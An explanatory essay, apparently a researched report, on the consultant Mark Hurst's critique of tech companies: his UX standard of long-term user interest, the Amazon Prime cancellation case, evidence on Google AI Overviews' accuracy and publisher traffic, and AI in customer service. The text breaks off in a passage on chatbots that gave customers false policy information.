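# Mark Hurst on AI, User Experience, Search and the Quality of Information

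## Mark Hurst's work and the standard behind the criticism

Mark Hurst is a consultant, writer and radio host in New York who has worked for about thirty years on making digital technology better for the people who use it. He founded the consultancy Creative Good in 1997, and since 2017 he has hosted Techtonic, a weekly technology show on the radio station WFMU. Much of his recent criticism concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Hurst argues that companies push AI into products against their users' interests, that AI answers make web search worse, and that AI-generated junk makes it harder for people to tell what is true.

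Hurst judges AI by a standard he brought from an older trade, user experience (UX). The term refers both to how a website, app or other digital product works for the person using it and to the profession of designing that experience. Customer experience is broader and covers everything a customer goes through in dealing with a company, including its products, messages and support.

### From Creative Good to Techtonic

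Hurst holds two computer science degrees from MIT, according to Creative Good's *About Mark Hurst*. Before starting Creative Good, he ran product development at Yoyodyne, an early internet marketing company. Hurst (2017) recalled in *Creative Good has turned 20. Here's what I've learned* that he was 24 and broke when he registered the firm in January 1997. He told the podcaster Minter Dial in *Minter Dialogue with Mark Hurst* (about 2024) that the web attracted him because small teams could build their own interfaces without following Microsoft's rules.

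InfoWorld magazine named Hurst "Netrepreneur of the Year" in 1999, according to Edge's *Mark Hurst*, and his email newsletter, which he began in 1998, at one point had more than 39,000 subscribers. Around the peak of the dotcom boom, Creative Good converted a sweatshop in Manhattan's Garment District into an office, and then laid everyone off. Hurst told that story in 2003 at the first Gel (short for Good Experience Live), the conference he founded after the crash. Row transcribed the talk in *Mark Hurst*.

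In the same year he opened This Is Broken, a website where he asked people to send in photographs of things they thought were broken. Rosenberg (2003), in *The good and the broken*, described a talk that July in which Hurst urged designers to look beyond button placement and link colours and ask what their goals were and whether their design helped or hurt the user. In 2013 Hurst and his business partner published the book *Customers Included*. In *New book* (2013), Hurst described its question as "Why do companies so often fail to give customers what they want?"

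Techtonic began in the fall of 2017, and Hurst hosts it as a volunteer. He told Dial that he started it to speak out about the largest technology companies, which he had come to see as exploiting the users they claimed to serve. The newsletter still runs, and Gel returned in October 2026 after a break of several years.

### Watching customers instead of asking them

Early UX work was fairly simple. The designer Andy Budd (2022) recalls that practitioners talked to users, which businesses had rarely done about their websites. He says they then catalogued everything on a site and rearranged it to match how users thought about the subject rather than how the company had organised its departments. *Looking Beyond User-Centered Design*, published in A List Apart, describes the usual process as research, followed by sketches, prototypes and rounds of testing.

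Hurst's method has one firm rule, which is never to ask customers what they want. He explained to Dial that customers are not designers, so inventing the product is not their job. But they can show their own experience, including their goals and annoyances, better than anyone on the team. The researcher therefore sits beside a customer, watches the part of the day that the product is meant for, and works out what Hurst calls the "key unmet need", which the customer may not be able to name. The team then builds for that need instead of whatever the boss favours.

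Creative Good ran these observations as "Listening Labs", with the client's executives in attendance. Their presence mattered because Hurst thought the main obstacle was political. In the interview *Mark Hurst Talks About Listening* (Hurst and Grossman, about 2010), he said that most executives who praise listening to customers would admit, if they were truthful, that they had never once watched a customer. He said the biggest single factor in making a company customer-centred was a chief executive who cared about it. If the chief executive did not care, he advised UX staff to find another job.

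Hurst expected that a product people found easy would make their lives better and also raise profits or cut the cost of service. *Customers Included* describes companies such as Google, Walmart and Ford that spent heavily on products without first watching the people who were supposed to use them. These examples make a decent case that ignoring customers can be expensive, though they were picked by someone who sells the kind of help they recommend. They don't show whether a company might do even better by studying its customers closely and using what it learns against them, which Hurst later came to think had happened.

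Hurst's standard is to build something that acts in people's long-term best interest. He first published it in July 2020 as "a simple tech ethic" and repeated it in *A new year to make tech better*. The most important part is "long-term". Hurst gave Dial the example of two tables on Broadway, one with free donuts and one with free vegetables. The donuts would go first, and a company that looked only at that would conclude that people want donuts. In Hurst's view, then, heavy use of a product does not show that it is good for its users.

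Someone still has to decide what a person's long-term interest is, and Dial objected that "good" depends on whose perspective one takes. Hurst answered with a minimal standard. He said the leaders of Facebook and Instagram knew from internal research that their products harmed teenage girls and carried on because the products made money. One can condemn that without settling what "good" means. The standard is less helpful for judging products that many people like and that do moderate or disputed harm.

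### "Why I'm losing faith in UX"

Hurst (2021) gives up on much of his own profession in *Why I'm losing faith in UX*, a column published on 28 January 2021. He divides the profession's history into three periods.

Hurst calls the years from 1997 to 2007 the golden era. Companies in retail, finance, healthcare and travel were willing to pay to listen to customers because they saw a material benefit from products that really were better.

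Hurst calls the years from 2008 to 2018, when UX teams lost influence, "the slide". He says one major cause, among several, was that people trained in finance moved from Wall Street to Silicon Valley after the financial crisis and brought a get-rich-quick mentality with them. Senior managers now cared about data and algorithms. Hurst recalls giving a talk on his book at a large travel company in 2014, after which the UX team took him aside and one designer told him, "We're lying to our users." The designer explained that managers regularly ordered misleading designs, apparently because they raised profits.

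The third period, which began a few years before the column, is "the redefinition". Hurst thinks UX teams at the biggest firms, already weak, then began working against users. He proposed that "UX" now stand for "user exploitation", meaning design that serves a company by misleading or trapping the people who use its products. He also blamed Stanford's design school because he thought its "design thinking" had given companies, including the e-cigarette maker Juul, a respectable language of empathy for exploitative products. He also saw harm beyond the exploited users, since New York's vaccine-booking websites were close to unusable in the middle of the pandemic while the best-paid designers worked on deception.

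### The Amazon Prime case

Hurst's worked example was the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership. He chose Amazon because the company had once led the field in UX, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, had talked about customer experience in every interview. The process should have been one page with a cancel link, but it had become six pages.

The details came from the Norwegian Consumer Council's *You can log out, but you can never leave* (2021). The council, a state-funded consumer body, described "dark patterns", interface features that push people into choices that benefit the provider and often lose them money, time or privacy. Its test for subscriptions was that leaving should take no more effort than joining, and Amazon's pages failed it in several ways. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) noted that a button for ending membership was labelled "Cancel My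 Benefits" later in the process, and that customers who reached the end received an email headed "Oh no! Your Prime benefits are ending!" with a bright yellow button for continuing. The number of clicks could hardly be meant to prevent mistakes, since nobody would find the cancellation page by accident.

MyJoyOnline reported at the time that Amazon denied the cancellation process was unfair or difficult. Amazon then changed the process in stages. According to Deceptive Patterns' *Norwegian Consumer Council complaint against Amazon Prime*, it first made the button labels clearer and shortened the text, which the council considered too little, and had changed its cancellation practices further by July 2022.

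The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further, accusing Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly making it hard to leave. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. The FTC also quoted internal comments that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer".

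According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the court rejected several of Amazon's defences before the jury trial opened in Seattle on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on the trial's fourth day. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Two executives who were defendants paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

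No jury reached a verdict, and PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* quotes Amazon as saying that it and its executives had "always followed the law". Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that the company said it had already made the required changes, in some cases years earlier. Still, the internal comments strongly support Hurst's 2021 claim, based only on the Norwegian complaint, that the six pages were deliberate.

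### The replies, and what they leave of the history

The best-known rebuttal, Berkun's *How To Put Faith in Design*, came within a week. Berkun argued that Hurst had misidentified what he had lost faith in, because UX is a set of skills, like carpentry, and one can't lose faith in carpentry. He wrote that founders promise investors growth and profit, and hire designers, like everyone else, to deliver them. Carmakers had to be shamed into fitting seat belts and cigarette companies fought for decades against admitting harm, so he found it odd that designers were surprised when technology companies behaved the same way. He added that Amazon's customers were happy even with bad UX because they cared more about low prices, fast delivery and easy returns. He advised designers to move into jobs where they made the decisions, get better at persuading those who did, or work somewhere with higher standards.

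In *No, an exploitative product is not "great"*, Hurst (2021) disputed Berkun's remark that a user experience can be great "in one sense" while the product exploits people, arguing that exploitation rules out greatness, however popular the product. He wrote that customers were content with Amazon partly because they did not know how it operated, and he cited an FTC filing according to which Amazon had taken nearly a third of its delivery drivers' tips.

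This is a fair ethical answer to the point about happy customers, but it does little to rebut Berkun's historical point, which described how companies behave and hardly endorsed it. One of the anonymous designers whose letters Hurst printed underneath had reached a similar view, suspecting that the problems "have always been there".

Hurst's earlier writing supports that designer. In January 2017, looking back over twenty years, Hurst wrote that exactly the same problems came up in his consulting as in 1997, and that companies still did not significantly include customers in decisions about products or strategy. This is hard to reconcile with a golden era that ended in 2007. He later told Dial that Facebook, Google, Amazon and especially Microsoft had shown their present tendencies from the beginning, which also doesn't fit the description of Amazon as a fallen leader. Hurst repeated the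 claim about bankers moving west in *I founded Creative Good 25 years ago today* (2022), but he didn't give figures for how many moved or trace a particular design decision to them in either column.

The claim that UX people lost influence has better support, though other designers explain it differently. In *How We've Avoided UX Disillusionment*, Arledge agreed that veterans were unhappy and connected this with UX jobs moving from agencies into companies, where the work became "product design", meaning the quick, consistent production of finished screens with little research. He wrote that UX was doing fine at his own agency. In 2017, Hurst had similarly complained that companies used their internal UX teams to confirm what leadership had already decided.

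The true history is probably plainer than the column's. Companies listened to customers while that was the way to grow, and some of them used the same skills against customers once that was more profitable. The standard of long-term interest holds even if there was never a golden era.

### "AI is spackle"

Hurst turned to the new wave of AI in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT set off the boom. In *AI is spackle*, Hurst (2023) placed himself between two camps. The boosters included the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that June that AI would save the world. The catastrophists, as Hurst called them, foresaw doom either for society or for the technology itself; he mentioned the writer Ted Gioia, who had reported that demand for AI was already shrinking. Hurst felt closer to the catastrophists but thought both camps overstated how much AI mattered.

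Hurst defined AI as "the use of complex algorithms on massive sets of data" and suggested that "massive spreadsheets" would be a more accurate name. He compared it to spackle, the paste people use to fill cracks and holes in a wall before painting. Spackle is cheap, dull and useful, but nobody would build a house out of it. Similarly, he thought AI could supply some boilerplate language or a quick sort function for a programmer. It might even serve as an alternative to a search engine for low-stakes questions, since "one can never be 100% confident in the answers". Hurst argued that AI should be used "for – at most – an occasional input helping an actual expert", that humans should stay in charge, and that the economy should not rest on AI.

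Hurst's definition doesn't fit very well with the spackle comparison. The definition includes champion chess programs, which beat experts rather than fill small gaps in their play. The comparison was really about the text generators of 2023.

Hurst's description no longer fits what AI does, even for text and code. Coding agents now write, run and correct whole programs from a short description, while Hurst had in mind a quick sort function. His "at most" was a judgement about the AI programs of 2023, and it becomes less accurate as AI improves.

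Hurst could reply that he wrote about what AI should do, and that people still need to check the result. That defends "keep humans in charge", but not "at most" or "occasional". His warning about trusting the answers has held up better. Chatbots still present false statements as fact, and someone who types a question into a search box usually can't test the answer the way an engineer can test a program by running it.

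## Do AI answers make Google Search worse?

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. These are AI-written summaries that appear above the links on many search results pages. Hurst devoted an episode of Techtonic to the launch within a week. By July 2025, Google was reporting more than two billion users. Google and its critics have argued since the launch about whether the summaries are accurate and whether people still visit the websites that supply the information.

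### How Google makes an Overview

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) says that Overviews are written by a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, that works alongside the ordinary search system. The system retrieves web pages relevant to the question, the model writes a short text from those pages rather than from memory, and Google attaches links so that readers can trace the claims. Google argues that this design makes Overviews less prone to fabrication, meaning false statements presented as fact.

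Retrieving pages doesn't ensure that they are accurate, though. Soon after the launch, Overviews advised people to put glue in pizza and to eat rocks. A critic brought up these mistakes again in NPR's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026). The glue advice came from an old Reddit joke, and the advice about rocks came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. In both cases the system found a page that matched the question and summarised it as if it were serious.

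The New York Times reported other kinds of error in an article that the Miami Herald also ran, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the hall's own list of members, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcaster, showed that outsiders can also plant an answer. He published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists.

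### "What's eating Google?"

Hurst (2024) commented briefly on the launch in the playlist notes for the 20 May episode of *Techtonic with Mark Hurst*. He wrote that Google had abandoned "Don't be evil" years ago and that things had "gotten even worse". He called the new AI features bizarre and objected to more surveillance, citing a demonstration in which an AI assistant used a phone's camera to remember where an employee had left her glasses. He added that Google would apparently offer a "Web filter" to remove "all the AI nonsense".

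Most of the argument about search came from articles Hurst quoted. The Associated Press reported that the new search engine would often favour AI responses over links, which might speed up searches but also disrupt the traffic websites depend on. Samantha Cole of 404 Media, a technology news site, wrote that users hated AI-generated results. The writer Cory Doctorow asked why Google would build a language model to sort through garbage when it could stop serving it. He answered that Google held about 90% of the search market by paying other companies to send it their users, which cost less than being the best search engine.

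That August, a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, in part through such payments, and Hurst held a "Google antitrust decision party" on the show. The ruling supports Doctorow's account of why Google could get away with a worse product, but it doesn't show whether AI answers make Search worse.

The episode relied on an example from Cole, who had searched for "what are some foods that end in um". The Overview returned a list of three-letter foods, including "ahi", "eel" and "cow". Hurst also mentioned a more ridiculous list containing "applum" and "bananum", but added that it was not known whether Google had really produced it.

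During the show, listeners tried similar questions about fruits instead of foods. One got "larum" and "durum", which is a wheat, from ChatGPT, with a note that these might not be well-known fruits. Another thought the question was badly worded, asked ChatGPT for fruits that end with the letters "um", and got "plum" and "persimmon". Six minutes later, the same listener reworded the question again and got only "plum". Someone who typed "fruits that end in um" into Google also got "plum".

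Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so spelling puzzles are harder for them than they look. These puzzles are also a poor guide to how Overviews handle questions that people depend on. The exchange does show how much an answer can change with the wording, and that the wrong answers looked much like the right ones. Everybody listening could see that "persimmon" doesn't end in "um". When one listener asked whether Google would eventually lose customers over bad results, another replied that Google was betting its users didn't know what the results should be.

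### Google's case

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, answered the early mockery in a blog post at the end of May 2024. Reid blamed satire, misread questions and subjects with little good information online. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* called the post "Google's excuses".

The stronger argument for Overviews is that they let people ask for what they want. In a talk excerpted in WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Reid contrasted a search for nearby hikes with a request for a whole day out, with good views, dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with easy parking. With a list of links, the user has to plan that day through several searches. Xu and colleagues' findings fit this argument quite well. They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 64.7% of those that began with a question word, but only 9.5% of the rest.

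In August 2025 Reid also claimed that people were searching more, that total clicks from Google to websites were roughly stable year over year, and that the clicks were of better quality, meaning fewer people came straight back. Google didn't publish the data behind these claims.

Google then designed the whole page around longer questions. In May 2026, as NPR reported, it redesigned the search box to expand as the user types and accept pictures, videos and files, and it began merging AI with traditional web search. Reid said that "Google Search is AI Search through and through". Two years earlier, Hurst could point listeners to a filter for avoiding the AI. Users can still switch some of it off, but they have to look for how to do it.

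### How often the answers are right

The widely reported figure that about 90% of Overviews are right comes from Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI models, ran the test at the request of The New York Times. It gave Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. One AI model judged whether each Overview contained the right answer, another judged whether the cited sources supported every claim in it, and people checked a small sample of the verdicts. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer version of Gemini.

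Of the 1,609 Overviews from the second round that Oumi could assess fully, only 39% were correct and had every claim supported by their sources. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, Overviews became more accurate but harder to check. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Google replied that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb responded to the first point that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made. The second point is fair, because many everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's, although the test also leaves out requests for advice that have no short correct answer.

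Xu and colleagues used popular searches instead. They broke 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them, compared with a third in Oumi's test. Part of the gap is probably because Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links highlighted, whereas Xu and colleagues read the full text of the cited pages. Oumi's stricter test is closer to what people experience when they click a link to check an answer, but the full-text test is better for judging whether the model made something up.

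An Overview in that sample contained about 13 claims, so a rate of 11% means more than one unsupported claim per Overview on average. The cited pages didn't address most of these claims, though some may have had support on Facebook, YouTube or other social sites that Xu and colleagues left out. For 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the Overview or the cited pages contradicted each other.

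In the same study, the websites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, while those in the ordinary first-page results averaged 0.61, though many sites had no score. So Overviews seem to draw on better sources than the links underneath them, which counts against the idea that they merely summarise garbage. But nearly 30% of the cited websites didn't appear in the first-page results. Doctorow asks why Google doesn't improve the links, and that is still a good question if Google can find more credible sites for its summaries.

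One popular use of the 91% figure is wrong. The Times article multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes that every search produces an Overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their searches. At that rate, the total would be about seven million an hour, and this still assumes that Overviews get ordinary questions wrong as often as difficult trivia.

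In 2023 Hurst advised keeping AI for low-stakes questions, but that is hard to do when Google shows AI answers to people who didn't ask for them. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 26.6% of their health searches, about twice the rate for their whole sample, though they ran only 278 health searches.

### Fewer clicks

The best-known evidence on whether people still visit websites is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the Overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview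 and 16% of visits to pages without one, though Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds.

Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The study did have weaknesses. Pew reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an Overview, so some pages may have looked different when the user saw them. More importantly, Overviews tend to appear for questions, and people might click less after asking a question even without an Overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Pew's data, controlling for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained, but they did not claim that Overviews caused it.

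An experiment has since dealt with that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who installed a Chrome extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over two weeks, on searches that would normally show an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search and people who didn't made 0.61, so Overviews cut clicks by about 38%. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that Overviews caused the drop.

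The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and the paper is a preliminary draft, so the exact percentage may not hold for everyone. But the experiment contradicts both parts of Google's defence. People with Overviews didn't search more often. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen added that those who clicked through to a website didn't stay longer and were no less likely to leave immediately.

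The experiment also did not support Cole's claim that users hated Overviews. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, and the two groups gave nearly the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The extension sent a third group to Google's fully conversational AI Mode. That group was clearly less satisfied, and many of its members dropped out or installed other software to get around it. People seem much more willing to accept a summary above the links than to lose the links.

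The loss is more serious for publishers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website outside Google. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. Overviews can't explain the whole decline in traffic, because it is measured from two years before they existed. One of Hurst's listeners, who ran a one-person business, also said during the May 2024 episode that visits to her website had collapsed over the previous year. Still, at least half of the pages that Xu and colleagues found in Overviews carried display advertising, so publishers often lose income when fewer people visit.

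Google loses little from this. Agarwal and Sen found no drop in clicks on its sponsored links, though they could have missed a small one. During the period Xu and colleagues studied, publishers could keep their pages out of Overviews only by using controls that also affected how those pages appeared in ordinary search. This is the best support for Hurst's suspicion of Google's motives. Users may not notice a difference this year, but Hurst's standard is people's long-term interest, and Overviews depend on somebody continuing to write the pages they summarise.

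### Satisfied or misled

A search without a click can be a success. Someone who wants to know when the Bob Marley Museum opened has no reason to go further after reading the correct date. But the Times found that Google gave the year as 1987, when the museum had opened in 1986. A person who believed that answer would also have left without clicking, so a record of clicks would not distinguish their search from a successful one.

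Asking people whether they are satisfied also doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) improves on general surveys by asking users of an unnamed search engine to rate each AI overview on a five-point scale right after the search. But someone who has just read a plausible wrong answer may well give it the top rating.

A better experiment would give people questions with checkable answers, randomly decide who sees an Overview, and then record what each person believes and how sure they are. Google would have saved the Overview group time if they were right just as often with fewer clicks, but misled them if they were wrong more often and just as confident. The group without Overviews is needed because people also pick up false information from links. Agarwal and Sen's extension could randomly assign people to the two groups,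 but they measured how good people thought the information was, not whether people ended up correctly informed.

Until someone runs that test, the accuracy figures are the best guide. Since about nine in ten answers are right even on difficult trivia, most people who stop at the Overview probably get a correct answer. The rest will rarely learn that theirs was wrong, because almost nobody opens the sources, and the sources often don't show whether the answer is right. Overviews probably make search more convenient for most people looking up quick facts, but they make it worse for anyone who trusts an answer without checking when a mistake would do serious harm.

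### The Munich ruling

In a German case about liability for those mistakes, the Munich I Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction to a publishing house and its subsidiary on 28 May 2026. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Overviews for searches that included the word "scam" had linked the two companies to dubious business practices and subscription traps. The claims were false, and the underlying information was about other, unrelated companies.

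Google argued that its search engine merely displayed other people's information, so it was liable only after learning of an obvious violation. German courts had long accepted this argument for links. The Munich court held that an Overview was Google's own statement, because it arranged the material in its own way and made assertions that appeared in none of the cited pages. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court also considered whether people need Overviews. Earlier courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but the Munich court reasoned that people can find their way around the web without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen's study gives this some support, since most participants did not notice that the Overviews were gone.

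The court also rejected the defence that users can check the links. Google repeated it after the judgment, telling reporters that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But in Pew's data, users clicked a cited source in about one in a hundred visits.

Liability has a downside for users too. TCI Law pointed out that the safest course for Google would be to stop Overviews from stating anything negative about companies or people, which would leave someone who asks about a suspicious email without a warning. As a first step, the firm suggested replacing the small grey note at the end with a prominent disclaimer at the top. The injunction is provisional and doesn't bind other courts, and Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management. Germany's Federal Court of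 Justice may settle the wider question first, in an appeal from a court in Hamm that reached a similar result under unfair-competition law.

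## Do customers want AI in products and customer service?

Hurst thinks many companies besides Google have added AI to products without anyone asking for it. He raised the issue on Techtonic on 23 September 2024 and again in his newsletter four days later. In 2026 he turned to customer service, where a person with a problem often can't get past the company's AI.

### "What if no one wants AI?"

In the notes for the Techtonic episode *What if no one wants AI?*, Hurst (2024) argued that the AI bubble was ready to pop, that companies were jamming AI in everywhere, and that its spread would ruin people's day if nothing changed. Most of the notes are quotations from news articles, with short comments by Hurst.

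The silliest examples were sports equipment. The "huupe" is a $10,000 basketball hoop with a screen for a backboard and a camera on top, and New York City had put one in an East Village park. A week later, according to the news site Gothamist, the screen showed a "no internet connection" alert while two friends played at an ordinary hoop a few feet away. A startup called Kabata had raised $5 million for dumbbells that use AI to count repetitions and track speed. In the Creative Good newsletter *Full of slop until the bubble pops* (2024), Hurst joked that they dealt with "the sheer pain of counting reps". The joke leaves out the dumbbells' most useful feature. They also vibrate when the lifter's form needs correcting, and people pay trainers for that help.

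LinkedIn was a more serious example. 404 Media had reported that the site, which Microsoft owns, appeared to have started training AI on its users' data before it updated its terms of service. Users could opt out in the privacy settings, but LinkedIn had opted everyone in by default, and Hurst objected that it hadn't notified anybody. This is close to what he calls user exploitation, because people can't refuse something they don't know about.

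Hurst accepted that AI has some legitimate uses, but he listed several drawbacks: surveillance, inaccurate results, embedded bias, security risks, and the energy and water used for computation he considers unnecessary. Buyers can weigh some of these drawbacks for themselves. But the energy and water use largely affects other people, so it would remain an objection even if the product sold well.

Hurst pointed to Vivaldi, a web browser whose developers refused to add AI features, as a hopeful sign. One of the developers called large language models "confident-sounding lying machines". Hurst gave no figures on whether the refusal had won Vivaldi new users. Such figures would have been better evidence about demand than the refusal itself.

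The best evidence in the episode notes is an experiment reported by CNN. Dogan Gursoy of Washington State University and colleagues described products such as vacuum cleaners, televisions and health services to people, with or without mentioning AI. Mentioning AI lowered people's intention to buy in every case. The experiment tested only the effect of mentioning AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have liked the AI feature if they had used it, or whether they would have paid for the same feature under another name.

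### The USAA fraud alert

In July 2025, Hurst wrote in *Customer service is broken* (Creative Good, 2025) about "sludge", the hassle that customer service departments force on people, and promised to say more about customer service and AI. He took up the subject in March 2026 in *The forgotten superpower of listening to customers* (Hurst, 2026). The column's main example is a fraud alert from USAA, a financial services company whose credit cards he had long used happily.

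Hurst didn't answer a phone call from a number he didn't recognise. He then got a voicemail, a text and an email about a suspect charge on his USAA card, each giving a number to call back. Scammers send messages like these, and the usual advice is to call the company on a number from its own website. Hurst logged in to USAA's site, but the callback number wasn't on the contact page. It wasn't on his card either, and a web search didn't connect it with USAA.

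He then called USAA's main number, and an AI voice bot answered. It offered no option for discussing fraud alerts. Hurst managed to get it to read out some recent transactions, and nothing seemed wrong with them. He went back to the website and searched his account pages, which didn't mention an alert or that USAA had by then turned off his card. Finally he called again and reached a human agent, who quickly solved the problem.

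Hurst proposed that USAA show fraud alerts in the customer's online account, and that the callback number in its messages match one on the website, and preferably also one on the card. Neither fix needs AI, and a company could discover both by watching one careful customer deal with an alert.

The voice bot was only one of the failures. The messages included a number that nobody could verify, and the website hid the card's status. A human agent who could tell Hurst no more than the bot did couldn't have helped him either. Hurst added in a postscript that AI had probably flagged the suspect charge, and had done so effectively. The case is therefore better evidence that USAA hadn't tried out its own process than that AI makes service worse.

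It is also a single case, which Hurst remembered because it was unusual for a company he liked. It shows that a business can spend heavily on technology and still miss something basic, but not how often that happens.

### Why people call

Hurst made a more general argument three years earlier, after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that he expected many customer service jobs to go away. In *Why customers don’t want chat bots*, Hurst (2023) replied that a chatbot can answer ordinary questions, such as a bank balance, but that customers can already get those answers from the app or website. He argued that they contact customer service when the problem is too specific or messy for the app. His example was a credit card that had stopped working, perhaps because of a strange charge the day before, which is almost exactly what later happened to him.

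This argument explains why a bot could do well in a demonstration and still annoy real callers, but it assumes that callers have tried the app first, and many haven't. A contact-centre specialist quoted in Communications of the ACM said that AI now handles tasks such as password resets, balance checks and appointments in place of human agents, and claimed that customers were happy to leave these to a computer.

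Other evidence mostly supports Hurst on harder problems. The consultancy Bain, in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), recommended human agents with AI support for complex cases, because customers often find a machine's answer hollow even when the bot is capable. Vivek Astvansh, a marketing professor at McGill, analysed more than 500,000 service interactions and found that human agents followed and mirrored customers' language better than chatbots did, according to McGill University's *Despite rapid rise of AI chatbots in customer service* (2025). That is a much larger sample than one credit card, but an agent can follow a customer's language without solving their problem.

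Christian Terwiesch, a Wharton professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that tools like ChatGPT get companies about 80% of the way, and that adding a human for the rest is expensive and complicates the work.

### Could AI make good service affordable?

The most ambitious case against Hurst comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Wang (2026), in *The internet ruined customer service. AI could save it*, argues that the internet let companies sell to millions of people but not give them all personal attention, because that depended on the number of staff. A luxury house such as Hermès earns enough from each customer to pay for someone who knows their tastes, but an airline or phone company doesn't, so its customers get an automated phone menu.

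Wang argues that AI will make it cheaper for companies to give customers attention, and that they will then give far more of it. He compares this with email, which cost almost nothing to send, so people wrote many more emails than they had ever written letters. An AI agent could remember each customer's history and contact them about a failed payment before they noticed it. Such an agent with access to USAA's fraud system could have told Hurst in one call that the alert was real and the card had been turned off.

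Wang's firm has a financial interest in Decagon, which sells AI service agents and which the firm has backed since it was founded. The article's results come from Decagon's customers. One of them, the financial company Chime, reported that its contact-centre costs fell by more than 60% and that its Net Promoter Score, a measure of customers' satisfaction and loyalty, doubled. If that is right, cheaper service needn't be worse. But Wang doesn't describe a comparison group or say what else Chime changed at the time.

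Wang also reports that "deflection rates", the share of contacts the AI handled without a human, were above 80%. Like a count of Google searches without clicks, this figure doesn't show whether people got what they needed. Hurst's first call to USAA also ended without a human, and a company that looked only at deflection would count it as a success.

Wang's description of the ideal has a further problem. A great concierge at Hermès, Wang writes, is "a salesman in disguise", and AI could merge service with selling at every business. A customer might welcome an agent that knows everything about them and can fix their card, but by Hurst's standard of long-term interest, they should be much more careful if it is also used to sell them things.

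A less ambitious argument for AI is that human service is often terrible. In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans*, Luu describes trying to sort out a case between a dentist's office and the health provider UW Health, whose staff refused to talk to the dentist's office until pressed repeatedly. Luu makes a good point that any replacement should be compared with the service people actually get. But Luu thinks an ordinary phone menu or web app for scheduling, without AI, would have been far better than those staff, which is much like Hurst's conclusion about USAA.

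### Bots that invented policies

The USAA bot gave Hurst too little information. Two better-known bots, which don't appear in Hurst's columns on customer service, gave customers false information.

Jake Moffatt was travelling because of a bereavement when Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy full-price tickets and claim a refund afterwards. The airline didn't allow this. He paid over $1,600 instead of a bereavement fare of about $760, and in February 2024 a small claims ruling ordered Air Canada to compensate him, as Fisher (2025) reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*.

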